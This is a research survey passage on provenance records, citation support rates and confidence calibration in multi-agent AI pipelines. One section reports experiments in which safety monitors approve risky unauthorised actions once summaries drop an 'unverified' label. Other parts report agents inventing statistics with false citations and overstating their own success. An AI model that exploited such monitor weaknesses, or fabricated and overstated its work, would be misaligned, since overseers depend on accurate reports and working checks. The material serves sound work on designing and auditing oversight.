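Provenance also helps with errors that get through. Suppose someone discovers the misread figure after the average has appeared in a summary, a chart and two reports. A program can follow the links forward from the figure, mark each affected item as unverified and send the calculation back to the analyst, so nobody has to remember or search for every place that used the figure. The program can also trace the figure back to the version of the extractor that misread it. If a software update caused the extractor to misread a certain type of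 table, the program can use the record to list every other figure that version extracted from such tables.

How much this search finds depends on which links it follows. Following links that show what each step used will turn up nearly everything the error could have affected, including sentences whose writer opened the average and ignored it. Following only links that show derivation gives a shorter list but misses any influence that nobody recorded. For a serious error, it makes sense to start with the longer list.

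A provenance chain mainly saves the human reviewer time. If a link to the exact cell cut a check from five minutes to one, the reviewer could examine 480 claims in an eight-hour day instead of 96. If the claims were chosen at random and every check were correct, the reviewer would catch about 24 of the 50 wrong claims instead of five. The one-minute figure is a guess, and a tired reviewer could still click the link without comparing the numbers. The links could also help decide which claims the reviewer sees.

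### Measured effects on debugging

The best direct evidence concerns accuracy rather than speed. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 140 runs by coding agents on 14 tasks and asked three language models to identify the fault that the agent had been working on. The models were right in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs when given the record, but none was right in more than 17% when given only the final code. Five people also read one record for each task, and the majority correctly identified the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks.

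The record probably doesn't account for all of this gap. Readers who received it also received the output of a failing test and a list of code changes, both of which contain strong clues about the fault. The scores may also be somewhat high, because people who re-marked a sample of the answers were stricter than the models that marked them all. Adding a separate log of the agents' model traffic and processes changed the scores by two percentage points or less, so the extra data did not make the fault easier to identify.

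Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how well people might search a record after an incident. In a simulated failure, they looked for the entry showing which safety rule the system had applied to a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Someone reading the matches in random order would read about 40 on average before finding it. A search of the structured record returned only the right entry. The structured search was also better for checking whether one agent had delegated the command to another. The text search for that returned 13 matches, one of them relevant.

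The researchers chose the questions themselves. They also compared their system with a very basic log, and a mature logging product would probably do better than the text search. Most of the improvement came from storing information in labelled fields, which doesn't require hash chains or a blockchain. A team that mainly wants easier debugging could start with those fields.

### Storage, latency and privacy

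In the same study, the full recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log. This is negligible next to a model call that takes seconds. About one event in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch that the recorder then had to sign. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in the plain log, so 100,000 events would need about 51 megabytes. Saving every source document and prompt could take much more space. Posting the batch hashes for 100,000 events was projected to cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

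Searching gets slower as the log grows. In tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), one kind of query took about 0.16 seconds on a log of 50,000 lines, and a query in the opposite direction took 0.68 seconds. That is fast enough for a person investigating an error, but the delays could add up if a checkpoint ran such a query for every claim. Writing to the log can also become a bottleneck. The flight recorder puts all events through a single queue, which should avoid the silent losses that the same paper reports when several processes write at once.

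A permanent record can conflict with privacy, because prompts and source documents may contain medical details or confidential business information, and people may have a legal right to have their data erased. Deleting an entry from a hash chain would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* calculates the chain from hashes of the content and stores the content separately in encrypted form, so an operator can erase the content and still verify the chain. The flight recorder gives each event its own encryption key, so an auditor can receive keys to only the events they need. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that destroying keys may not satisfy European data protection law in every case.

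Erasure also makes provenance less useful to a reviewer. If an operator erases the source table from the example, reviewers can still use the log to prove that the extractor recorded 21% on a certain date, but they can't use it to find out that the right figure was 12%.

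## How can a traceable claim still mislead?

A provenance chain shows where a claim came from, but the claim can still be wrong or less certain than it looks. In the running example, the link might be wrong because the writer's sentence cites a paper that doesn't mention the symptoms. The link might lead to the right table, but the source might be wrong because the journal misprinted 12% as 21%. The claim might also have lost its verification status, if the extractor marked the figure as unchecked and a later agent dropped the mark.

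Comparing the claim with the cited page would catch a wrong link but not a misprint on the page, because then the claim and the page agree. If the claim's status is lost, the claim may still be true, but the reader doesn't know that nobody has checked it.

### How often do citations support their claims?

Researchers commonly measure citation quality by recall and precision. Recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. Precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany. If a report makes ten claims that need citations, cites one correctly and leaves the other nine uncited, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%.

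In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check answers from four AI search engines. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

Newer studies cover Google's AI Overviews, which are generated answers at the top of search results, and deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test by the startup Oumi for the New York Times, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examines the same product claim by claim. For research agents, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results that Du and colleagues published in 2025. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in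 *Cited but Not Verified*, and Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, made their own measurements. In the order just given, the results were:

| System | What the researchers counted | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews (Oumi's later test) | Correct answers that the linked pages fully support | 44% |
| Google AI Overviews (claim by claim) | Single claims that the cited pages support | 89% |
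| Research agents in 2025 | Citations whose page supports the claim | 78–94% |
| 11 commercial models in 2026 | Pairs of claim and citation in which the page supports the claim | 39–77% |
| Three open research systems in 2026 | Claims needing a citation that their citations support | 7–59% |

The two results for AI Overviews don't necessarily conflict. If each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, an answer with seven claims has about a 56% chance of containing at least one that is (1 − 0.89⁷ ≈ 0.56).

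Oumi tested AI Overviews in October and again the following February, after Google had upgraded the model behind them. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. But among those correct answers, the share that the links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures mean that answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% of the total to 40%. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, Google objected that the test questions came from a benchmark that contains errors. Oumi also used a model to judge whether the links supported the answers, and that model can make mistakes.

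Onweller and colleagues checked whether each link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether the page supported the facts in the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of pages that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reviewer who opens a link and skims the page would usually find the right subject, and could easily take that as confirmation of the claim.

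More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

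The scoring was strict. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it. They also judged each citation separately, so a sentence that needed two sources could fail even if it cited both. The paper mentions 130 questions, but all the success rates in its main comparison are consistent with a sample of 30 questions per model, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

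### Where do unsupported claims enter a pipeline?

Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported claims back to the agents that introduced them. A language model compared each sentence with the material received by the agent that wrote it, and checked for invented content, reliance on uncited material, and missing or incomplete citations. If the sentence passed, the model repeated the comparison for the agent that had supplied the material. On a sample of 50 sentences, the model's labels matched human labels 76% of the time.

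Agents that summarised or quoted one document at a time made mistakes in about 1–15% of the items sampled. Agents that combined documents made mistakes much more often. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the agent that wrote research notes from those summaries made mistakes in 71%.

In AI-Q's final reports, 85% of errors began with the orchestrator, the lead agent that assembles the report. About 70% of those were missing or incomplete citations or reliance on uncited material, and the rest were invented content. Low citation recall therefore doesn't mean that most of a report is false. More seriously, TrajectoryKit, the weakest system, which uses a much smaller model, often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

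An error can also keep its citation as it passes through the pipeline. In some cases Hirsch and colleagues traced, one agent wrote an unsupported statistic with a citation, and later agents copied both word for word. Checking only for consistency between steps would have found nothing wrong.

AI-Q's citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% when its orchestrator was given extracts from the original sources instead of research notes. In a separate test, telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised precision to 91.0%. Each change also raised recall from 64.5% to about 70%, but the standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so chance could explain some or all of that rise.

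### Do readers check the citations?

A citation can increase trust even if nobody opens it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the presence of citations among the shortcuts that people wrongly use to judge accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding and colleagues, 2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

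Few people check sources in everyday searches. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had a summary. A professional reviewer probably opens sources more often, but a link is still no substitute for a verification status.

### When the source is wrong

A claim can match its source and still be false. Asked when the Bob Marley Museum opened, Google's AI Overview answered 1987 instead of 1986. According to The Decoder, it had drawn on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism site but misread it, naming the Neuse River instead of the Little River. Comparing each answer with the cited page would catch the river mistake but might miss the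 wrong year.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the quality of sources was largely independent of how accurately answers reflected them, so a pipeline needs to check both. A simple list of suspect websites may not help much. Facebook, the second most-cited source in Oumi's test, appeared in 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones, too small a difference to make it a useful warning sign.

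A second source, such as the trial registry, can expose such an error only if its information didn't come from the first. In an agent pipeline, the "source" may also be text written by another model. ModelScope's MS-Agent, one of the systems Hirsch and colleagues tested, sometimes cited its own agents' notes instead of the original documents.

### Does passing through a tool justify a claim?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that agent software often fails to separate how a claim arrived from whether there is reason to believe it. They call it "semantic laundering" when a poorly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and the system then accepts it as well supported without new evidence.

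Suppose an agent calls a "risk expert" tool to assess a task. The tool passes the request to a second language model, which rates the risk as high. The software records this rating as a tool result, just as it would a sensor reading. The agent then bases its decision on the second model's assessment as if it were an observation.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a step strengthens a claim only if it adds a new observation or a new, validated rule of inference, such as a mathematical derivation. They divide tools into three kinds. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, return information about the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations in a fixed way. Generators, such as language models, produce new statements, which the system shouldn't treat as observations.

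Their main result, the "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing", makes three assumptions about the software:

- It treats statements by agents and outputs from tools as interchangeable.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- It lets statements written by models influence how firmly it asserts a claim.

Under these assumptions, one model's statement can serve as evidence for another's, and the software can't rule out circular justification. A better model wouldn't solve this, because it would still produce statements instead of observations. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the argument depends on whether real systems meet them. Romanchuk and Bondar illustrate the problem with simplified code and don't measure how often laundering happens. They accept that the result no longer applies if the software distinguishes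 generators from other tools.

Their rule against counting model output as evidence seems too strict. A model's verdict can be evidence if someone has measured how often the model is right. In the running example, a checker that catches 80% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones would pass 931 correct claims and 10 wrong ones. A claim that passed would be 98.9% likely to be right, compared with 95% before the check. The measured error rates justify the extra confidence, whether or not the checker runs as a tool.

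Classifying tools is also not enough. Romanchuk and Bondar count database queries as observers, but a database can store a model's mistakes. If the extractor saved the 21% figure in a database, a later query would accurately return it, and the misreading would then count as an observation. The empty contact file in the AI Village gained credibility in a similar way. The provenance record therefore needs to show who or what wrote the content and which tool retrieved it.

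### What happens when the word "unverified" disappears?

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what happens when a claim keeps its wording but loses its verification status. The experiments concern monitors, models that decide whether to approve an agent's action. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that a monitor should approve only with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Another 16 actions were routine and safe, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. Each action came with one of four notes:

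| Condition | What the note said about authorisation |
|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing |
| Marked unverified | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" |
| Status missing | "this action is authorized" |
| Marked verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" |

Hu tested nine open models and two that companies host, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. For the open models, the approval rate is the average probability that the model assigned to "approve". For the hosted models, it is the share of approvals among five sampled answers per action. These are the results for six of the eleven monitors on the risky actions:

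| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Status missing | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the "unverified" wording raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. All eleven monitors treated a claim with no status almost the same as a verified one, with differences of less than six percentage points, but only five responded strongly to the label. Qwen2.5-3B rarely approved a risky action without a claim of authorisation, but nearly always approved one when the note included a claim labelled as unverified.

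The removed wording also named the agent that made the claim, but the missing name was probably not the main cause. When Hu replaced "UNVERIFIED" with "requester-reported", Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky actions, up from 16% under the original label in the same test. Recording who made a claim therefore does not replace recording whether anyone has checked it.

Hu also tested two existing collections of harmful or unsafe requests. Adding a claim of authorisation without a status label raised average approval from 16% to 30% on one and from 53% to 74% on the other. When the claim was labelled "unverified", average approval still rose to 23% and 63%. For some monitors, leaving out an unverified claim may be safer than passing it on with a label.

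### How handoffs lose the status

Agents routinely shorten text before passing it on. Hu had two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, check how five models handled the status label in 60 summaries. The models dropped the label in 10–13% of cases, and dropped or weakened it in 17%. Almost all the losses came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Compressing a note for an agent's memory removed the status much more often. Mistral-7B dropped it from 36% of notes and Llama-3.1-8B from 90%. The same Llama model had kept it in all 12 of its summaries, so the task seems to have mattered more than the model's general ability.

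Hu then put the steps together. One agent proposed an action and marked its authorisation unverified, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised the note, and Qwen2.5-7B compressed it for memory before a monitor made the decision:

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, label intact | Risky actions approved after the pipeline | Safe actions refused, label intact | Safe actions refused after the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
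| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

The label had also made the monitors refuse legitimate requests. Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16 safe actions when the label was present, although none of them needed special permission. The monitors seem to have treated "unverified" as a general warning instead of checking whether the action required authorisation. When the label was lost, they became more likely to approve any request, legitimate or not.

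This makes the rise in risky approvals harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-14B approved 57% of risky actions after the pipeline, but it had approved 75% in the earlier experiment when the note made no claim. The pipeline may mostly have removed a warning that had made this monitor unusually strict. Of the 15 risky notes that lost their status, 11 also lost the claim of authorisation, so a bare claim can't explain those approvals.

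A better summariser only partly solved the problem. When Hu replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of notes that kept some wording about the status rose from 59% to 98%, but the two monitors tested still approved 48% and 43% of risky actions, down from 58% and 53%. The new summaries often stated that the action was authorised and added only at the end that verification was not available. Restoring a lost label at the end of a note lowered approval by 15–27 percentage points, but approval remained between 41% and 69%.

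### Why not tell the monitor to distrust unverified claims?

Hu tried this on six open models. The new instruction was to accept authorisation only if the note explicitly called it verified, and otherwise to refuse the action or refer it to someone. With this instruction, removing the "unverified" wording no longer affected Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B, but its effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B grew. Llama-3.1-8B became much more likely to refuse safe actions, even when the note called their authorisation verified.

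The results varied because each model still had to interpret both the instruction and the note. Better models might follow the instruction more consistently, but if summaries also dropped the word "verified", a monitor that followed the instruction perfectly would refuse actions that someone had properly approved.

Hu's exact percentages probably don't apply to current systems. Hu wrote the main test actions by hand and used mostly small models as monitors. The open models in the main test had at most 14 billion parameters, and Hu did not test the most capable current models as monitors. The memory results matter more for builders, because any pipeline that stores shortened notes can lose the status, however good its monitor is.

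### Can structured data preserve the status?

Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the specific claim, and having the monitor read it directly. Hu did not build or test a complete system of this kind, but did test whether a structured label survives a summary. The test presented the same information as ordinary prose, as a field in JSON (a standard text format for labelled data) or as bracketed tags, and two models judged whether the status survived:

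| Summariser | Prose | JSON field | Bracketed tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 10% | 23–35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20–25% | 85–88% | 35–42% |

The format that worked best with one summariser was the worst, or nearly the worst, with the other. A structured field offers little protection if a model can rewrite it along with everything else.

A safer design would keep each claim's status out of the text that models rewrite. Ordinary software could give each claim an identifier and store its status in a separate record. Agents would pass on the identifier with the text, and a checkpoint would look up the status before accepting the claim. If the identifier were missing or had no status, the checkpoint would treat the claim as unverified. Hu cites several recent proposals for similar designs. AI-Q's citations improved when its orchestrator read source extracts instead of notes, which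 gives some indirect support for avoiding rewritten text but was not a test of stored statuses.

Like a hash chain, a separate record can't correct an entry that was wrong from the start, so each status still needs to include what the check covered.

A cautious rule for combined claims would mark an average as verified only if every figure in it had passed a check. If a random 90% of figures had passed, only about 59% of averages of five figures would qualify (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The other 41% would carry warnings, which reviewers might soon learn to ignore. Checking the most widely used figures first would remove many of those warnings, because one figure can appear in several averages.

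## How well do agents know when they are wrong?

Confidence-based review works only if wrong claims tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones. In recent tests, the scores AI agents gave their own work often separated the two poorly.

### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated score matches how often outputs are right, and a discriminating score ranks right outputs above wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other. The table gives three invented scores for the 1,000 daily claims in the running example, 50 of which are wrong:

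| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong claims among the 100 with the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every claim | 0 | 0.048 | 0.50 | About 5 (a random choice) |
| 60% for every right claim, 50% for every wrong one | 0.405 | 0.165 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 80% for 200 claims (40 wrong), 98.75% for the other 800 (10 wrong) | 0 | 0.042 | 0.82 | About 20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. To calculate it, a tester sorts the outputs into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its outputs that are right:

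ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of outputs, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that are right and confₘ is their average confidence. For the 60%/50% score, the gap between accuracy and confidence is 40 percentage points for the 950 right claims and 50 for the 50 wrong ones, so the weighted average is 40.5 points.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

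Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it can still mislead someone choosing which claims to review. In the table, the constant 95% confidence has a much better Brier score than the 60%/50% confidence values, even though the 60%/50% values identify every error.

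AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommend reporting all three kinds of measure together because the measures can rank the same scores differently.

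Scores that are calibrated but useless also occur in practice. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested a score based on the token probabilities of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an open coding model, on Python tasks. The score had an ECE of only 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.520. Giving every task a confidence of 35.6%, the share of tasks the agent solved, would have produced almost the same Brier score.

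A risk-coverage curve shows how well a score would work if a pipeline used it to accept outputs automatically. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted, and risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. With the third score in the table, accepting everything gives a risk of 5%, and accepting only the 800 high-confidence claims gives 80% coverage and a risk of 1.25%. With the constant score, the risk is about 5% at any coverage. The curve doesn't measure some problems that matter for agents, such as the half-finished work left when a pipeline stops a run partway.

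### Where confidence scores come from

A language model assigns a probability to each token it might produce next. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a confidence score with almost no extra computation, if the model's provider makes them available. But the average partly measures how predictable the wording is. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, and a model that divides its probability between them gets a lower confidence score than it should.

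Any model can be prompted to give its confidence as a percentage, but that number is generated text, and nothing ensures that it matches the model's success rate.

Another method is to run the extractor ten times and count how often it gives the same figure. If eight of the ten runs return 12%, the confidence score is 80%. This takes ten times as much compute, and a misreading that occurs in every run scores 100%. The method is also harder to apply to agents, because two runs can take different actions that are equally good.

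A separately trained estimator learns from finished runs whose outcomes are known. The one in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) summarises an agent's token probabilities in 48 measures, such as how much the probabilities vary within a step and how they change between steps. A simple statistical model converts these measures into a probability of success. Mammen and colleagues' estimators instead use the internal activations of the agent's model, the numbers it computes while producing each action, so they need access to the model itself.

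Disagreement between checkers can also serve as a score. If a second model reads 12% where the extractor read 21%, the figure should be checked again. Agreement is less informative when the checkers tend to miss the same errors.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given suitable prompts. Agents are much worse at predicting whether a long task will succeed.

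Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, when it could see only the task and the existing code, and again when it could also see the finished change. In a third condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the finished change before giving an estimate.

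| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before | Average forecast after | After looking for bugs | AUROC in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

Every average forecast was too high, and none of the AUROC values was far above chance. For all three models, discrimination was slightly worse after the agent saw the finished work than before. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code raises the agent's confidence. But the differences could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards.

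Telling reviewers to look for bugs made their forecasts less overconfident. In one task, a change that was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new type of identifier failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer had noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out, and had given it 25%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding instructions lowered forecasts by about the same amount for good and bad work (11 and 12 percentage points), so the agent became more pessimistic but no better at spotting failures. For Claude Opus 4.5, forecasts fell by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, which is more useful, but the difference could be chance.

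Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts of success during the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three-quarters. The halfway forecast was closer than the first to the true success rate of 27%, and ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.19. But confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, and AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts separate the two, dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

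Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite drift in Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked. They tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, and asked for a forecast of success after each use of a tool. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the difference. Kaddour and colleagues told the evaluator to consider signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues simply asked the working agent for its chance of success. All ten models were overconfident, and only four were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than at the first step. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

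Failing at tasks helped some models, but mainly by making them more cautious. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models could accept or decline nine coding jobs in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. Each model was given jobs of which it could solve about half. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 greatly increased their profits over the nine jobs, mostly by accepting fewer. Their ability to tell which jobs they could do improved only slightly, and every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%.

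Newer agents solve more of these tasks, which can reduce overconfidence even if their forecasts are no more informative. An agent that predicts a 75% chance of success on every task is overconfident by 40 percentage points if it solves 35% of them, but perfectly calibrated if it solves 75%.

### Correcting a score on held-out cases

Recalibration adjusts a confidence score using held-out cases, which have known outcomes and were not used to build the score. If an agent's outputs were right only 60% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, the pipeline can replace 90% with 60%.

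In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues popularised a simple recalibration method called temperature scaling, which divides the raw numbers behind a model's probabilities by a constant chosen using held-out cases. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Two common alternatives are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped curve that never decreases.

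These methods change the numbers but keep the cases in nearly the same order, so they do little for discrimination. They could turn the invented 60%/50% score into a perfect one, because the order was already right, but they could not do the same for the constant 95%. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The 0.01 is probably imprecise, because it comes from only 100 tasks. More importantly, an AUROC of 0.58 means the corrected forecasts would mostly stay near the 35% average, giving a reviewer little help in choosing between tasks.

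A trained estimator can improve discrimination too, because it uses more information. Zhang and colleagues compared theirs with simpler scores on eight benchmarks. These are the results on SimpleQA, which they used to test factual retrieval, and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests reasoning and expert knowledge:

| Score | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
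| Stated percentage | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities across the run | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.077 | 0.691 | 0.433 | 0.570 |
| Trained estimator | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On HLE, the trained estimator almost eliminated the calibration error of the stated percentage, reducing ECE to 0.031, but raised AUROC by only 0.03. Its scores are much better for estimating how often the agent fails than for identifying which answers are wrong. A Gemini model graded the answers and agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases they checked, so the true ECE could differ.

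An agent's internal activations may contain more information about whether it is wrong than its output does. In Mammen and colleagues' tests, an estimator that used activations from the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.65–0.84 across three open models and three kinds of coding task, compared with 0.45–0.70 for token probabilities. The models were small, and the researchers trained and tested each estimator on the same kind of task.

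### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. Suppose the extractor should miss the right figure in at most 10% of tables. The developer first needs a measure of how poorly a candidate figure fits its table, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives it. The developer calculates this misfit for the right answer in each of n held-out tables and sorts the results from smallest to largest. With an allowed miss rate of α, the cutoff is the value at position

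⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 held-out tables and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest value. For each new table, the extractor keeps every candidate whose misfit is no higher than the cutoff. If the set contains both 12% and 21%, the pipeline can send the figure for a check.

The guarantee applies to the average over many tables. The sets could contain the right answer for 99% of clearly printed tables but only 60% of badly scanned ones, as long as the overall rate was at least 90%.

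It also requires exchangeability. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines this as meaning that shuffling the held-out and new cases together would not change their joint distribution, so nothing about a new case shows that it came later or from somewhere else. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is hard to justify in real use because users adapt to earlier answers, sources change, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the models.

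Some methods relax the assumption. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) weights held-out cases according to how the new prompts differ from the old ones. This method needs enough new prompts to estimate the difference, but not their answers. Steps within one agent run are harder to handle because each step depends on the ones before it. A developer could instead treat each whole run as one case, as long as the agent and the mix of tasks stayed the same.

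### Confidence over many steps

Ten steps that are each right 95% of the time give the familiar 60% success rate only if they are independent. Otherwise, calibrated confidence at each step is compatible with a wide range of results. If all ten steps fail in the same runs, 95% of runs succeed, and if they all fail in different runs, only 50% do. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the formula

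P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the steps' outcomes. It has the same form as the joint-miss formula for two checkers. The formula doesn't describe agents that notice a failed step and try again, since their runs can succeed despite the failure.

Overconfidence at each step can matter more than correlation between steps. If a model is 95% confident in each of four independent steps, that implies an 81% chance of getting all four right. If its accuracy on each step is actually 80%, the chance is 41%. Lin and colleagues saw this effect when they had a model answer chains of four maths or trivia questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16–0.20 for single answers but rose to 0.36–0.53 when they multiplied the confidences to forecast the whole chain.

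A later step can also be rightly confident in its own work and still pass on a wrong result. The analyst in the running example could reasonably give its arithmetic a confidence score of 99%, even though the average includes the misread 21%. A useful score for the average has to cover its inputs as well as the calculation.

Feedback for correcting confidence scores comes late, often only when the run ends. Intermediate steps may have no clear right answer, so researchers commonly label every step with the final outcome. A thousand runs of 20 steps then provide 20,000 confidence scores but at most 1,000 independent outcomes.

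Averaging over an agent's steps can conceal large errors in its confidence. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, on 300 questions that required combining facts from several articles. After each step, the model output a probability that its final answer would be right. Its average forecast was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. The model succeeded in 77% of three-step runs but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit, and its confidence did not fall enough to reflect this. Recalibrating the forecasts with isotonic regression on all steps together reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

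A pipeline would therefore need to check calibration separately for early and late steps. It should also compare the score with a simple forecast based on the number of steps taken. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat that forecast.

Training can make forecasts more informative. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding it when its confidence at each step matched the outcome of the whole run. The tasks came from three simulated environments and included household chores and online shopping. On recorded runs, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. When the trained agent carried out household tasks itself, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not fall.

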